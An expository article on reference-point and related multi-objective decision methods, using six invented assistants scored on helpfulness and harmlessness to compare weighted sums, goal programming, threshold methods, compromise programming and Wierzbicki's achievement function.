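# Reference-point methods for choosing one policy from a Pareto front

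## Conflicting objectives, the Pareto front and the reference point

Reference-point methods are techniques for choosing one option when several objectives conflict. The decision maker, the person or body whose wishes the choice should serve, names a desired level for each objective, such as cost, pollution or output. Together these levels form the reference point, and a function built around them selects one of the available options. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) traces the approach to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where researchers developed it from about 1980 to analyse environmental models. Engineers later used it in design.

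The same choice comes up in training AI systems. In machine learning, a policy is a rule for acting, so a trained assistant is a policy. A developer who trains several versions has several candidate policies and usually has to choose one to release.

Developers commonly want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but some requests bring these goals into conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a request for a US senator's home address. An answer that supplied an address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a refusal scored −0.46 and 15.13. For a second request, which asked for help with a phishing website, an answer that declined but offered legitimate guidance scored 11.81 and 12.31, while a bare refusal scored −5.06 and 18.50. Many people would prefer the answer with guidance because it gains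 almost 17 points of helpfulness and loses only about 6 of harmlessness. That comparison assumes that a point is worth roughly the same on both scales, which the scores don't guarantee.

Some pairs of objectives don't conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better agent harnesses, the software around a language model that lets it carry out tasks. On one security benchmark, the search ended with a single harness that was best on both objectives. In such cases there is no trade-off, so the decision maker doesn't need a method for choosing.

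### Six assistants and what dominance can settle

We can compare the methods by hand using a small, invented example. Suppose a developer has trained six assistants and scored each from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 50 |
| C | 62 | 62 |
| D | 50 | 80 |
| E | 20 | 95 |
| F | 60 | 58 |

Assistant C beats F on both objectives, so nobody who wants more of each has a reason to release F. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An option is Pareto optimal when no available option dominates it. A, B, C, D and E are all Pareto optimal, because switching between any two of them raises the score on one objective and lowers it on the other. Their five pairs of scores make up the Pareto front.

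Dominance removes F but doesn't rank the other five, which include an assistant that helps with nearly anything and one that helps with very little. In Wierzbicki's words, Pareto optimality "tells us only which decisions to avoid". Classical decision analysis treated this as a defect and added a utility function, a formula for the decision maker's preferences, to get a single answer. Wierzbicki saw the remaining freedom to choose as an advantage, because people's preferences change while they are deciding. But they still need a way to steer among the remaining options.

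Dominance also depends on which policies are available. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across all the training configurations, and a straight line accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Training for both at once produced another point on the same line. Yet the training data contained models that scored highly on both. Gathering information with tools and then offering the user clear options, without acting directly, was a fairly simple strategy that usually did well. So the front that a developer sees may reflect what the training runs happened to find, and a better assistant could dominate several of the old ones.

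An option is weakly Pareto optimal when no available option is better on every objective at once. A seventh assistant scoring 95 for helpfulness and 15 for harmlessness would be weakly Pareto optimal, because no assistant exceeds 95 for helpfulness. But it would not be Pareto optimal, because A is equally helpful and 5 points more harmless, so releasing the seventh assistant instead of A would have no benefit. Some selection formulas can return options like this one. Miettinen (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, notes that analysts sometimes accept them because they are easier to compute.

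The other variant is stricter. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, wanted to exclude options that are Pareto optimal only on a technicality, where a vanishingly small sacrifice on one objective would buy a comparatively enormous gain on another. Write fᵢ(x) for the value of option x on objective i. A Pareto-optimal option x⁰ is properly Pareto optimal if there is a finite number M such that, whenever some other option x is better on an objective i, there is an objective j on which x is worse and

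(fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x⁰)) / (fⱼ(x⁰) − fⱼ(x)) ≤ M.

The fraction is the gain divided by the loss. In Geoffrion's example of a failure, one objective is x² and the other is −x³, with x ≥ 0. At x = 0, neither objective can improve without worsening the other, so the point is Pareto optimal. But a small step to x > 0 raises the first objective by x² and lowers the second by x³, so the fraction is 1/x, which grows without bound as the step shrinks.

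This cannot happen in a finite list. Kaliszewski observes in *Weight versus reference point multiple criteria decision making methods* that every Pareto-optimal member of a finite set is properly Pareto optimal, because there are only finitely many ratios and one of them is the largest. The largest ratio for A is 2, because moving to B gives up 15 points of helpfulness for 30 of harmlessness. It is 1.5 for C and 1 for B and D.

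A finite bound may still be too large to be useful, so Wierzbicki held that applications need a bound fixed in advance. Suppose a developer rejects any assistant if switching to another would gain more than 1.8 points on one objective for each point lost on another. This rules out A and E and leaves B, C and D.

### The ideal, the nadir and the levels in between

The ideal and nadir points show the decision maker the range of each objective across the Pareto front. The ideal point combines the best value reachable on each objective separately, here (95, 95). No single assistant scores 95 on both objectives, but A does on one and E does on the other. The nadir point combines the worst value of each objective among the Pareto-optimal options, here (20, 20). Adding an assistant that scored 5 on both objectives would not change the nadir, because that assistant would not be Pareto-optimal. The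 decision maker can read both points from the table of six scored options, but the nadir is hard to estimate when there are three or more objectives and no list of options.

The reference point is the third, and the only one that comes from the decision maker. It need not be reachable. It may consist of aspiration levels, the values the decision maker would like to reach, and some methods also use reservation levels, the values that should be reached if at all possible. A developer might aspire to 70 on both objectives and set reservation levels of 45. None of the six assistants meets both aspirations. B, C, D and F meet both reservations, while A and E each fall far short of one.

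### Why a weighted sum never selects C

The usual way to choose among conflicting objectives is older and simpler than any of this. Give each objective a weight, multiply, add, and take the option with the highest total. Turning several objectives into one number that can be maximised is called scalarisation, and the weighted sum is its most common form. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. The totals are then:

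| Assistant | w = 0.3 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42.5 | 50 | 57.5 | 65 | 72.5 |
| B | 59 | 62 | 65 | 68 | 71 |
| C | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| D | 71 | 68 | 65 | 62 | 59 |
| E | 72.5 | 65 | 57.5 | 50 | 42.5 |
| F | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59 | 59.2 | 59.4 |

C does not have the highest total in any column, and testing more closely spaced weights would not change that. C's total is 62 for every weight w. B's total is 50 + 30w, which is above 62 when w is over 0.4, and D's is 80 − 30w, which is above 62 when w is under 0.6. Every possible weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so at least one of B and D always has a higher total than C.

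The reason is clear from a plot of the six assistants with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. Options with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. Maximising the total means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. The line through B and D joins all the points whose scores add up to 130. C's scores add up to 124, so C sits in a dent behind that line. Whatever the weights, the sliding line passes C before it reaches at least one of B and D. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation for any number of objectives, with a hyperplane in place of the line.

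A front with no such dents is called convex, and weights work much better on convex fronts. Geoffrion proved that maximising a sum with positive weights always yields a properly Pareto-optimal option, whether or not the front is convex. He also proved a converse: if the set of possible decisions is convex and every objective is a concave function of the decision (roughly, one with diminishing returns), then each properly Pareto-optimal option maximises the sum for some choice of positive weights. The converse can fail without those conditions, since C is properly Pareto optimal but no weights reach it.

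A developer could send each user to B or D at random with equal probability, and the average scores would be 65 on both objectives, better than C on each. If only long-run averages matter and such a mixture is allowed, missing C is no great loss. But half the users would then be talking to an assistant that scores 50 for harmlessness, and a developer who must release one system cannot use a mixture. C is the only one of the six candidates that scores at least 60 on both objectives, but weighted sums cannot find it.

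*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same gap in experiments on multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from several reward signals at once. Learners guided by a weighted sum had trouble finding solutions in the dents in the Pareto front. Learners guided by a Chebyshev function, which measures the largest weighted shortfall on any single objective, found several of these solutions but not all, and lost some they had found earlier in training. Training may therefore fail to reach an option even when the formula can select it in principle.

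Fixed weights are still normal in language model training, according to Lu and colleagues, who instead adjust the rewards during training. Their experiments support the geometric argument against fixed weights less strongly than the geometry itself does. One of their two methods keeps the ratio between the weights fixed and scales up the whole reward when the model improves on the front found so far, so its gains can hardly come from reaching dents in the front. They also found that models learn some objectives faster than others, which is a separate reason for fixed weights to do badly.

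### Asking for weights and asking for levels

Even on a convex front, someone has to choose the weights, and the six assistants show that weights are an awkward way to control which policy is selected. Any w between one third and one half selects D, and any w between one half and two thirds selects B. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.49 therefore changes nothing, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 30 points of helpfulness and removes 30 of harmlessness. Spacing the weights evenly does not solve this. Of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, four select E, four select A, one selects D, one selects B, and one leaves D and B tied. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, showed that evenly spaced weights can produce points that are unevenly spread along the front, even when it is convex.

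People tend to read a weight as a statement of importance, and Miettinen warns that this can mislead badly. In an example she cites, someone choosing a spouse compares three candidates on five criteria. The chooser gives by far the largest weight to the most important criterion, but the weighted sum selects the candidate who is worst on it. A sum lets strength on several less important criteria make up for weakness on the main one. Importance is also seldom constant. Ten more points of harmlessness may matter a great deal to a developer whose assistant scores 20 and very little to one whose assistant scores 90, but a weight treats the two gains as equal.

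The case for asking about levels instead goes back to Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*. He argued partly that comparing alternatives takes too long, and suspected that a senior official faced with a long series of such comparisons would send the analyst away. His main argument was about how people think. Economic theory describes a consumer as someone who ranks bundles of goods. Wierzbicki accepted that this may describe an anonymous agent in a market well enough, but argued that nobody actually shops that way. He went to the supermarket knowing that he needed milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and if he had money left he might add a toy and a gardening tool. He had goals, and he might raise them if they proved attainable. He reported thinking in much the same way when making decisions as a science manager.

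This evidence is thin, consisting of one man's account of his own shopping and a list of pointed questions. Wierzbicki himself granted that reference levels had not yet been widely tested in applications. Kaliszewski compared the two families of methods some years later and found "no decisive evidence" for either view of what decision makers can do. He guessed that comparing finished outcomes, from which a program can infer weights, suits analytical people, and that naming a reference point suits people who act on intuition and see a problem as a whole.

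Critics also raised the technical objection that using a reference point means choosing weights under another name, because the analyst has to decide how to measure closeness to the point and how to scale each objective. Wierzbicki replied that any measurement needs a reasonable scale, that picking one does not commit anybody to a rate of exchange between objectives, and that the weights implied by a decision can be worked out afterwards and inspected. This reply is only partly reassuring, since he also accepted that the option selected depends on the scaling, though he regarded that dependence as merely technical.

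The psychological complaint about weights is separate from the geometric one. The geometric failure comes from adding the objectives together. Miettinen points out that a weighted Chebyshev function, measured from a point slightly better than the ideal, can reach any Pareto-optimal option with suitable weights, and with equal weights it would select C. So a decision maker who is comfortable with weights can keep them and still reach options in the front's dents. Wierzbicki's argument about goals applies to people who are not comfortable with weights, and its force depends on how many such people there are.

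### A finished list or a search

In the example so far, the six assistants already exist and their scores are in a table. Miettinen distinguishes this situation, in which the alternatives are known in advance, from one in which only the constraints on the possible decisions are known and a computer has to search for good ones. Training an assistant is much closer to the second. Each candidate requires a training run, so a developer may prefer to build the preference into the search and train one system rather than train a whole front of systems and pick one.

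With a finished list, the developer can see C in the table, notice that no weights select it, and release it anyway. A direct search guided by a weighted sum provides no such table. The search moves toward B or D, C never gets trained, and the developer may well conclude that a balanced assistant was not possible. Reference levels can also guide a direct search, and Wierzbicki showed that the theory behind them holds for fronts with dents. A developer can therefore ask for 60 on both objectives before any assistant exists and without knowing the front's shape.

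## Goals, thresholds and ideal points: the earlier ways to use a target

Researchers were using targets to choose among options with conflicting objectives well before Wierzbicki proposed reference points. Goal programming selects the option closest to a set of goals. The threshold method maximises one objective and sets a floor for each of the others. Compromise programming selects the option closest to the ideal point. All three methods can select assistant C, which no weighted sum can select, but each can also give a poor answer or none at all.

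### Satisficing

Goal programming is closely related to a theory of how people make decisions. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people do, or can, rank every outcome and pick the best when a choice is at all complex. He suggested that they set an aspiration level kᵢ for each objective and consider an option x satisfactory when fᵢ(x) ≥ kᵢ for every i. When they examine options one at a time, they take the first satisfactory one. This is called satisficing, and it can save a lot of work. In two chess positions that Simon tried, eight moves by each player allowed about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

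Suppose the developer's aspiration levels are 60 for helpfulness and 58 for harmlessness. C and F both meet these levels, so the developer releases whichever of the two they look at first, which is C if they go in alphabetical order. Simon acknowledged that he had no theory of the order in which people look at options. He expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. Raising both levels to 61 would leave only C, but according to Wierzbicki, people who reach their levels easily usually raise them for later decisions and not for the current one.

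Simon anticipated the objection that someone selling a house may regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory but would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. He answered that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. That answer also works for a developer who must pay for another training run to see another assistant, but not for one who already has the scores of C and F.

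### Goal programming

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, dated the method to about 1952 and its name to about 1961. Their earliest example was a model of executive pay. The decision maker states a goal gᵢ for each objective, and the computer looks for the option x that minimises

Σᵢ (wᵢ⁺δᵢ⁺ + wᵢ⁻δᵢ⁻), where fᵢ(x) − δᵢ⁺ + δᵢ⁻ = gᵢ.

δᵢ⁺ is the amount by which x exceeds the goal, δᵢ⁻ is the amount by which it falls short, and neither can be negative. The weights wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ set the penalty for each point of surplus and shortfall. If all the weights are 1, the sum is the total distance from the goals. Splitting each deviation in two removes the absolute values, so if the objectives and constraints are linear, ordinary linear-programming software can solve the problem. Another version minimises the largest deviation instead of the sum.

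Goal programming does well when the goals are 70 on both objectives. It selects C, which is 8 points short on each, for a total distance of 16. The distance is 22 for F and 30 for B and D.

If the goals are lowered to (60, 58), F matches them exactly, so its distance is zero. C exceeds them by 2 and 4 points, so its distance is 6. Goal programming therefore selects F, although C is better on both objectives. The distance reaches its minimum of zero at the goal and grows again past it. Wierzbicki regarded this as the basic flaw of the method.

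One response is to set the weights on surplus to zero. C and F then tie at zero, and the software may return either. This reproduces Simon's rule, under which both are satisfactory. Penalising surplus is worse than satisficing here because it rejects C.

Such a penalty makes sense when the decision maker wants to hit a target and not exceed it. Charnes and Cooper describe a model for the US Coast Guard's work against oil spills, in which the goal was for inspectors to monitor between 20 and 40 per cent of oil transfers. The penalty was flat inside that range and could rise on either side. The developer wants more of both helpfulness and harmlessness, so this kind of penalty doesn't suit them.

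Dominated results also occur in examples that were not built to produce them. Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, tried eight pairs of goals on a small problem with two costs to minimise. When the costs could take any value, minimising the sum of deviations gave a dominated answer for three of the eight pairs, and so did minimising the largest deviation. When the costs had to be whole numbers, the failures rose to four and six respectively. For the attainable goals (5, 5), both methods returned exactly (5, 5), although a cost of about 4.29 on each was also attainable. Blaming this result on a badly chosen goal assumes that people can tell good goals from bad ones in the middle of a complex problem, which Ogryczak questioned.

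### What defenders of goal programming can say

Charnes and Cooper defended the method as a "work horse", strong and easy to use, in contrast to thoroughbreds that need expert handlers. Their applications included staffing models for the US Navy.

Another defence of goal programming is that it matches how organisations behave. Wierzbicki agreed, writing that many studies had observed people setting levels and stopping once they reached them, but he didn't think software should therefore do the same. In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, Wierzbicki (1980) imagined a boss who states aspiration levels and a staff that prepares plans to meet them. If the levels turn out to be easy to reach, a dedicated staff uses the surplus to improve the plan further. Real staff often don't, partly because they run out of time. A computer comparing C with F has time to keep improving the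 plan, so the fact that people often stop at their targets is a weak reason to program it to stop there too.

The decision maker can also repair the result afterwards. Miettinen describes Benson's test, which finds the largest total improvement on the selected option that makes no objective worse. If there is none, the option is Pareto optimal. Starting from F, the test finds C, with a total improvement of 6 points.

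Ogryczak went further and changed the formula itself. He gave surpluses a negative weight, so that they count in an option's favour. For objectives that the decision maker wants to maximise, his model first minimises

maxᵢ (wᵢδᵢ⁻ − vᵢδᵢ⁺),

with every wᵢ and vᵢ positive, and then breaks any tie by minimising the sum of the same terms. Take the goals (60, 58) again and set every weight to 1. F's two terms are 0 and 0, so its maximum is 0. C's are −2 and −4, so its maximum is −2. B scores 8 because it is 8 points short on harmlessness, and D scores 10. The lowest value is C's.

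Ogryczak proved that this model always returns a Pareto-optimal option. If option y dominates option x, then on every objective y's shortfall is no larger than x's and its surplus is no smaller, and on at least one objective y is strictly better. Then y's largest term is no higher than x's and its total is lower, so the model cannot select x. The proof doesn't require a convex front. He also proved that if any available option meets all the goals, the selected option does too.

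The practical defence still holds after this change, because a linear problem stays linear as long as each surplus weight is smaller than the matching shortfall weight. Ogryczak pointed out that ordinary spreadsheet software could handle it. The theoretical defence holds up less well, since goal programming had always assumed that weights are not negative, and Ogryczak called allowing negative ones a crucial change in its philosophy. He declined to debate whether the result should still be called goal programming. In substance it is an achievement function, the kind of formula that reference-point methods use, written in the notation of goal programming.

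### A floor for every objective but one

The threshold method, often called the ε-constraint method, treats the objectives unequally. The decision maker picks one objective ℓ to maximise and sets a floor εⱼ for each of the others:

maximise fℓ(x), subject to fⱼ(x) ≥ εⱼ for every j other than ℓ.

If the developer maximises helpfulness and sets a floor on harmlessness, the result depends on the floor as follows.

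| Floor on harmlessness | Selected assistant |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | A |
| above 20, up to 50 | B |
| above 50, up to 62 | C |
| above 62, up to 80 | D |
| above 80, up to 95 | E |
| above 95 | none |

A floor of 45 gives B, a floor of 55 gives C, and a floor of 97 gives no solution. Every Pareto-optimal assistant, including C, appears in the table because the method does not depend on the shape of the front. Floors are also easier to interpret than weights, and Miettinen expects decision makers to find them easier to set because they are values of the objectives themselves.

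When options tie, the software may return one that is not Pareto optimal. With a floor of 10, for example, it may return the seventh assistant from earlier, which scores 95 and 15 and ties with A. Miettinen states that the selected option is always weakly Pareto optimal, and that it is Pareto optimal if no other option ties with it. When a tie is possible, the developer can test an option by taking its own scores as floors and maximising each objective in turn. The option is Pareto optimal only if it solves all of these problems. The seventh assistant fails the test because maximising harmlessness with a helpfulness floor of 95 gives A.

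With many objectives, this test requires solving many problems. Adding a small reward for the other objectives takes less computation. If the developer maximises helpfulness plus one hundredth of harmlessness, A scores 95.2 and its rival 95.15. *Multicriteria Optimization (1979)* gives the underlying result that an option is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some strictly increasing function of all the objectives, subject to floors. The model library of the optimisation software GAMS includes a version of the threshold method with a similar adjustment.

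A more serious weakness is that floors are rigid. A floor of 50 gives the developer B, but a floor of 51 rules B out and gives them C, which is 18 points less helpful. Someone who chose 51 as a rough figure might well have preferred B, but would never see it. Miettinen calls bounds "a very stiff way of specifying preference information". The problem grows with the number of objectives, because it becomes easier to choose a set of floors that no option meets.

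Some limits are rigid, though. Simon's example was a plan for wartime mobilisation, which has to work within the available labour and steel-making capacity. Similarly, if the law required a harmlessness score of 97, "none" would be the right answer, because the developer could not release any of the six. Wierzbicki replied that many limits are less rigid. A manufacturer can sometimes get round one through ingenuity or by using more of another resource, and a strict inequality does not allow for that.

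Charnes and Cooper's pre-emptive goals are a softer alternative to thresholds. The computer first gets as close as it can to the most important goal and only then considers the next, so no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the first goal is a harmlessness score of 97, the result is policy E, which falls 2 points short. Because a goal can be missed, this method suits a strong wish better than a legal requirement.

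When the objectives vary smoothly, the threshold method can also show the decision maker roughly how much helpfulness they would lose by raising the harmlessness floor one point. The calculation produces a multiplier for each floor, and *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) sets out the conditions under which that multiplier equals the local rate of exchange between two objectives. A finite list like the six assistants has no such rates, so the developer has to move the floor and look again.

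### Distance to the ideal point

Goal programming goes wrong when an option exceeds a goal. Compromise programming avoids this by using the ideal point as the target, since no option exceeds it on any objective. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, developed the idea for groups, with each objective standing for one member's utility, and Zeleny developed it for decisions with several criteria. If zᵢ* is the best value of objective i, the selected option minimises

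(Σᵢ (zᵢ* − fᵢ(x))ᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

The number p controls how much large shortfalls count. At p = 1 the formula adds up the shortfalls, at p = 2 it gives ordinary straight-line distance, and as p grows without limit it approaches the Chebyshev distance, the largest single shortfall. From the ideal point (95, 95), the distances are:

| Assistant | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75.0 | 75 |
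| B | 60 | 47.4 | 45 |
| C | 66 | 46.7 | 33 |
| D | 60 | 47.4 | 45 |
| E | 75 | 75.0 | 75 |
| F | 72 | 50.9 | 37 |

At p = 1, B and D tie for first place. Minimising the sum of the shortfalls is the same as maximising the sum of the scores, so this is a weighted sum again and it misses C. C ranks first for all p above a threshold between 1.8 and 1.9.

Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, interpret p as a balance between the group's total utility and the regret of its worst-off member. For two objectives and a front without dents, they report that raising p lowers both total utility and the largest individual shortfall. The assistants show the same pattern, although their front has a dent. Moving from B to C lowers the total score from 130 to 124 and the largest shortfall from 45 to 33.

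Any finite p gives a Pareto-optimal result. The Chebyshev distance guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, because it counts only the largest shortfall. An assistant scoring 62 and 70 would tie with C at a distance of 33, despite being 8 points more harmless. But a finite p can still miss options in dents, even if the decision maker can weight the shortfalls. At p = 2, C comes first only when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.48 and 0.52. If C had scored 61 on both objectives instead of 62, it would not come first at p = 2 under any weights, but it still would under the Chebyshev distance with equal weights.

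Yu and Leitmann criticized the method themselves, because any distance ranks all the options, and that usually requires knowing more about the decision maker's preferences than anybody does. They gave the example of someone who knows only that a point on one objective is worth between one and three points on another, and compared imposing a distance on such preferences to cutting off feet to fit a pair of shoes. Suppose the developer thinks a point of harmlessness is worth between one and three points of helpfulness. At every rate in that range, D is worth more than C, and only D and E can come first. The unweighted distance at p = 2 still selects C.

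The decision maker also has little control over the target, because the available options determine the ideal point. Miettinen therefore classes the unweighted method among those that use no preferences. She considers it suitable when there is no decision maker to consult, or as a starting point for a dialogue.

Zeleny's method of the displaced ideal gives the decision maker more freedom, but only to choose targets well beyond what is attainable. Even when no assistant can reach the target on both objectives at once, the formula can select a dominated one. Suppose the target is (70, 70) and two new assistants score (70, 62) and (80, 62). The total distance is 8 for the first and 18 for the second, so the formula selects the first even though the second dominates it. To rule this out for the original six assistants, the developer has to set a target of at least 95 on both objectives.

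A developer who would be content with 60 and 58 therefore cannot use those numbers as the target. They have to express their preferences through the weights or p, which are harder to think about than levels. Wierzbicki thought this gave up the main attraction of goal programming, that people can name goals they actually have. He kept that freedom but replaced the distance with a function that keeps rewarding improvement after the goal is met.

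## The achievement function: how a reference point selects one option

An achievement function compares an option's scores with the reference point and turns the comparison into one number. The method then selects the option with the highest number. Wierzbicki required three things of the result, depending on how ambitious the reference point is:

- If no option reaches the reference point, the selected option should come uniformly close to it, without missing one level badly in order to meet another.
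- If the reference point is reachable with nothing to spare, the selected option should match it exactly.
- If the reference point is reachable with something to spare, the selected option should improve on it uniformly.

Goal programming fails when the goals can be exceeded, as when it returned F for the goals (60, 58). It can also fail when the goals cannot all be met. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, give an example with two costs to minimise. The goals are 0 and 3, but the first cost cannot fall below 1. Goal programming returns costs of 1 and 3, although 1 and 2 are available, because it counts a cost below its goal as a deviation.

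Wierzbicki explained the behaviour he wanted by returning to his picture of a boss and a staff. When the boss's levels are easy to reach, a perfect staff keeps improving the plan. When the levels are only just attainable, it delivers them and doesn't argue for something else. When they are unattainable, it admits this, brings the closest plan it can find and reports the disappointing results. He granted that only a computer program could always behave this way.

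He called this quasi-satisficing. The decision maker can still satisfice, by choosing levels intuitively and stopping when content, but the software optimises. It treats the levels as instructions and does not try to infer the decision maker's utility function. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, described the approach as combining satisficing, utility maximisation and goal-oriented planning. They reported that more than 50 research institutions had received experimental software built on it, which shows interest in the approach but not that it improved decisions.

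In the 1980 version of Wierzbicki's model, the boss and staff agree on what counts as an improvement on each objective, but the staff decides what "close" means and how to divide a surplus. Both choices vary with the achievement function.

### The smallest surplus plus a small sum

Write rᵢ for the reference level on objective i. The surplus of option x on that objective is fᵢ(x) − rᵢ, which is negative when x falls short. The function that Wierzbicki treats as the prototype is

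s(x) = minᵢ (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) + ε Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − rᵢ),

where ε is a small positive number. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the same function for objectives to be minimised, with each difference divided by a scaling coefficient. The six assistants share a scale from 0 to 100, so the plain version will do here. With ε = 0.01, three reference points give these values:

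| Assistant | (70, 70) | (60, 58) | (85, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50.25 | −38.03 | −20.10 |
| B | −20.10 | −7.88 | **−4.95** |
| C | **−8.16** | **2.06** | −23.01 |
| D | −20.10 | −9.88 | −34.95 |
| E | −50.25 | −40.03 | −65.10 |
| F | −12.22 | 0.00 | −25.07 |

For the reference point (70, 70), C is 8 points short on each objective. Its smallest surplus is −8 and its surpluses add up to −16, so its value is −8 − 0.16 = −8.16. B is 10 points over on helpfulness, but that barely offsets its shortfall of 20 on harmlessness.

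For the reference point (60, 58), F gets zero and C gets 2.06, so the method selects C, whereas goal programming selected F. For (85, 40), it selects B, which is 5 points short on helpfulness and 10 over on harmlessness. These differences are not very even, but no assistant on the list comes closer to both levels. If the developer names C's scores, (62, 62), as the reference point, C gets zero and every other assistant gets less, so the method selects C.

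The sign of the highest value shows whether the levels were attainable. An option that meets every level has no negative surplus, so its value is at least zero. If the highest value is below zero, no option meets every level. The size shows roughly how far the best option falls short of the levels or exceeds them, because a small ε keeps the value close to the smallest surplus. A value of −8.16 means that even the best assistant misses a level of 70 by about 8 points, and 2.06 means that (60, 58) leaves about 2 points to spare. A weighted sum doesn't give the developer this information, because C's total is 62 whatever the levels are.

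### Why the selected option is Pareto optimal

The proof is close to Ogryczak's proof for his goal programming model. If option y dominates option x, y's smallest surplus is no lower than x's, and the sum of y's surpluses is higher. Since ε is positive, s(y) is greater than s(x), so x cannot have the highest value. This holds for any reference point, reachable or not.

Without the small sum, the proof gives only weak Pareto optimality. If y is better than x on every objective, its smallest surplus is higher, so the plain minimum never selects x. But if y is better on only some objectives and equal on the rest, the two may tie. For the reference point (99, 10), A and the seventh assistant, which scores 95 and 15, both have a smallest surplus of −4. With ε = 0.01, A gets −3.94 and the seventh assistant −3.99, so A correctly ranks higher. Wierzbicki warned that such ties are common in practical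 models, especially linear ones, and complained that a Matlab optimisation toolbox used the plain minimum without alerting its users.

### What epsilon does to trade-offs

The small sum also limits the trade-offs that a selected option can leave unused. Suppose the method selects x, and switching to y would gain G points on one objective and lose L on the other. The switch lowers the smallest surplus by at most L and changes the sum by G − L. The value of y is therefore at least

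s(x) − L + ε(G − L).

This cannot exceed s(x), because x has the highest value. So ε(G − L) ≤ L, which rearranges to

G / L ≤ 1 + 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, the bound is 101, so switching from the selected assistant to any other gains at most 101 points for each point lost.

A developer can choose ε to get a particular bound. For example, ε = 1.25 gives the limit of 1.8 that ruled out A and E earlier. Moving from A to B loses 15 points and gains 30, a net gain of 15, so it raises the achievement function's value by at least −15 + 1.25 × 15 = 3.75. B therefore scores higher than A for every reference point, so A is never selected.

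The same inequality implies that a decision maker can select any option x whose trade-offs all stay within the bound. Using x's own scores as the reference point gives x a value of zero. Suppose some option y had a value above zero. Since y cannot dominate x, it must lose L on one objective and gain G on the other. Its value is −L + ε(G − L), which is positive only if G / L exceeds 1 + 1/ε. That trade-off would exceed the bound, so no option has a higher value than x.

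The proof does not require a convex front. C's largest trade-off ratio is 1.5, so the developer can reach C with any ε up to 2, although no weighted sum selects it. At ε = 3 the bound falls to 1.33, and the developer can no longer reach C. This is because a large ε makes the sum dominate, so the function behaves like a weighted sum. The same steps apply to three or more objectives with a loss on only one of them, if G is the total gain on the others.

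On a plot of the assistants, options with equal values of s lie on a corner that points down and to the left, whereas options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximising s slides the corner up and to the right until it touches the last available assistant. The corner can fit into a dent in the front that a straight line would pass over. With the plain minimum, the corner is a right angle. The small sum widens the angle slightly, so the steep edge falls 1 + 1/ε points for each point it moves to the right.

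In 1980, Wierzbicki concluded from the reachability result that the boss can obtain any of these options by changing only the reference point, whatever private priorities the staff has. One way is to set the reference point to the option's own scores, but the boss must know those scores or find them by trial.

Ogryczak and Lahoda don't use ε. Their two-step rule, the same as in Ogryczak's later goal programming model, uses the sum only to break ties on the smallest surplus. It always picks an option that meets every aspiration level if there is one, which the prototype doesn't quite guarantee. For the reference point (62, 50.05), C meets both levels and scores 0.12 under the prototype. B falls 0.05 short on harmlessness but exceeds the helpfulness level by 18 points, so it scores 0.13 and is chosen.

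The two-step rule has the opposite weakness, since it puts no limit on trade-offs. Suppose a new assistant scored 61.9 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness. For the reference point (70, 70), the two-step rule would still select C, giving up 28 points of harmlessness for a tenth of a point of helpfulness. The prototype would select the new assistant. Wierzbicki thought that decision makers rarely mind accepting a very small loss for a large gain, and he is surely right here. The two-step rule makes more sense when missing a level by any amount has consequences, as it might for a legal limit.

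### Why the sign cannot be exact

B's narrow win at (62, 50.05) shows a small flaw in the sign test. With the reference point (65, 50.1), no assistant meets both levels, yet B has the highest value, 0.05, despite being 0.1 short on harmlessness. If the highest value is negative, no option meets both levels, but a positive value means only that some option meets them or comes very close. With ε = 0.01 and a surplus of at most 75 on the other objective, any shortfall the test misses is less than 0.75 points.

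Wierzbicki called a function order-representing if its value is zero or more for exactly those outcomes that meet every level. The plain minimum has this property. He called a function order-approximating if its value may also be zero or more for outcomes that narrowly miss a level. The prototype is order-approximating but not order-representing.

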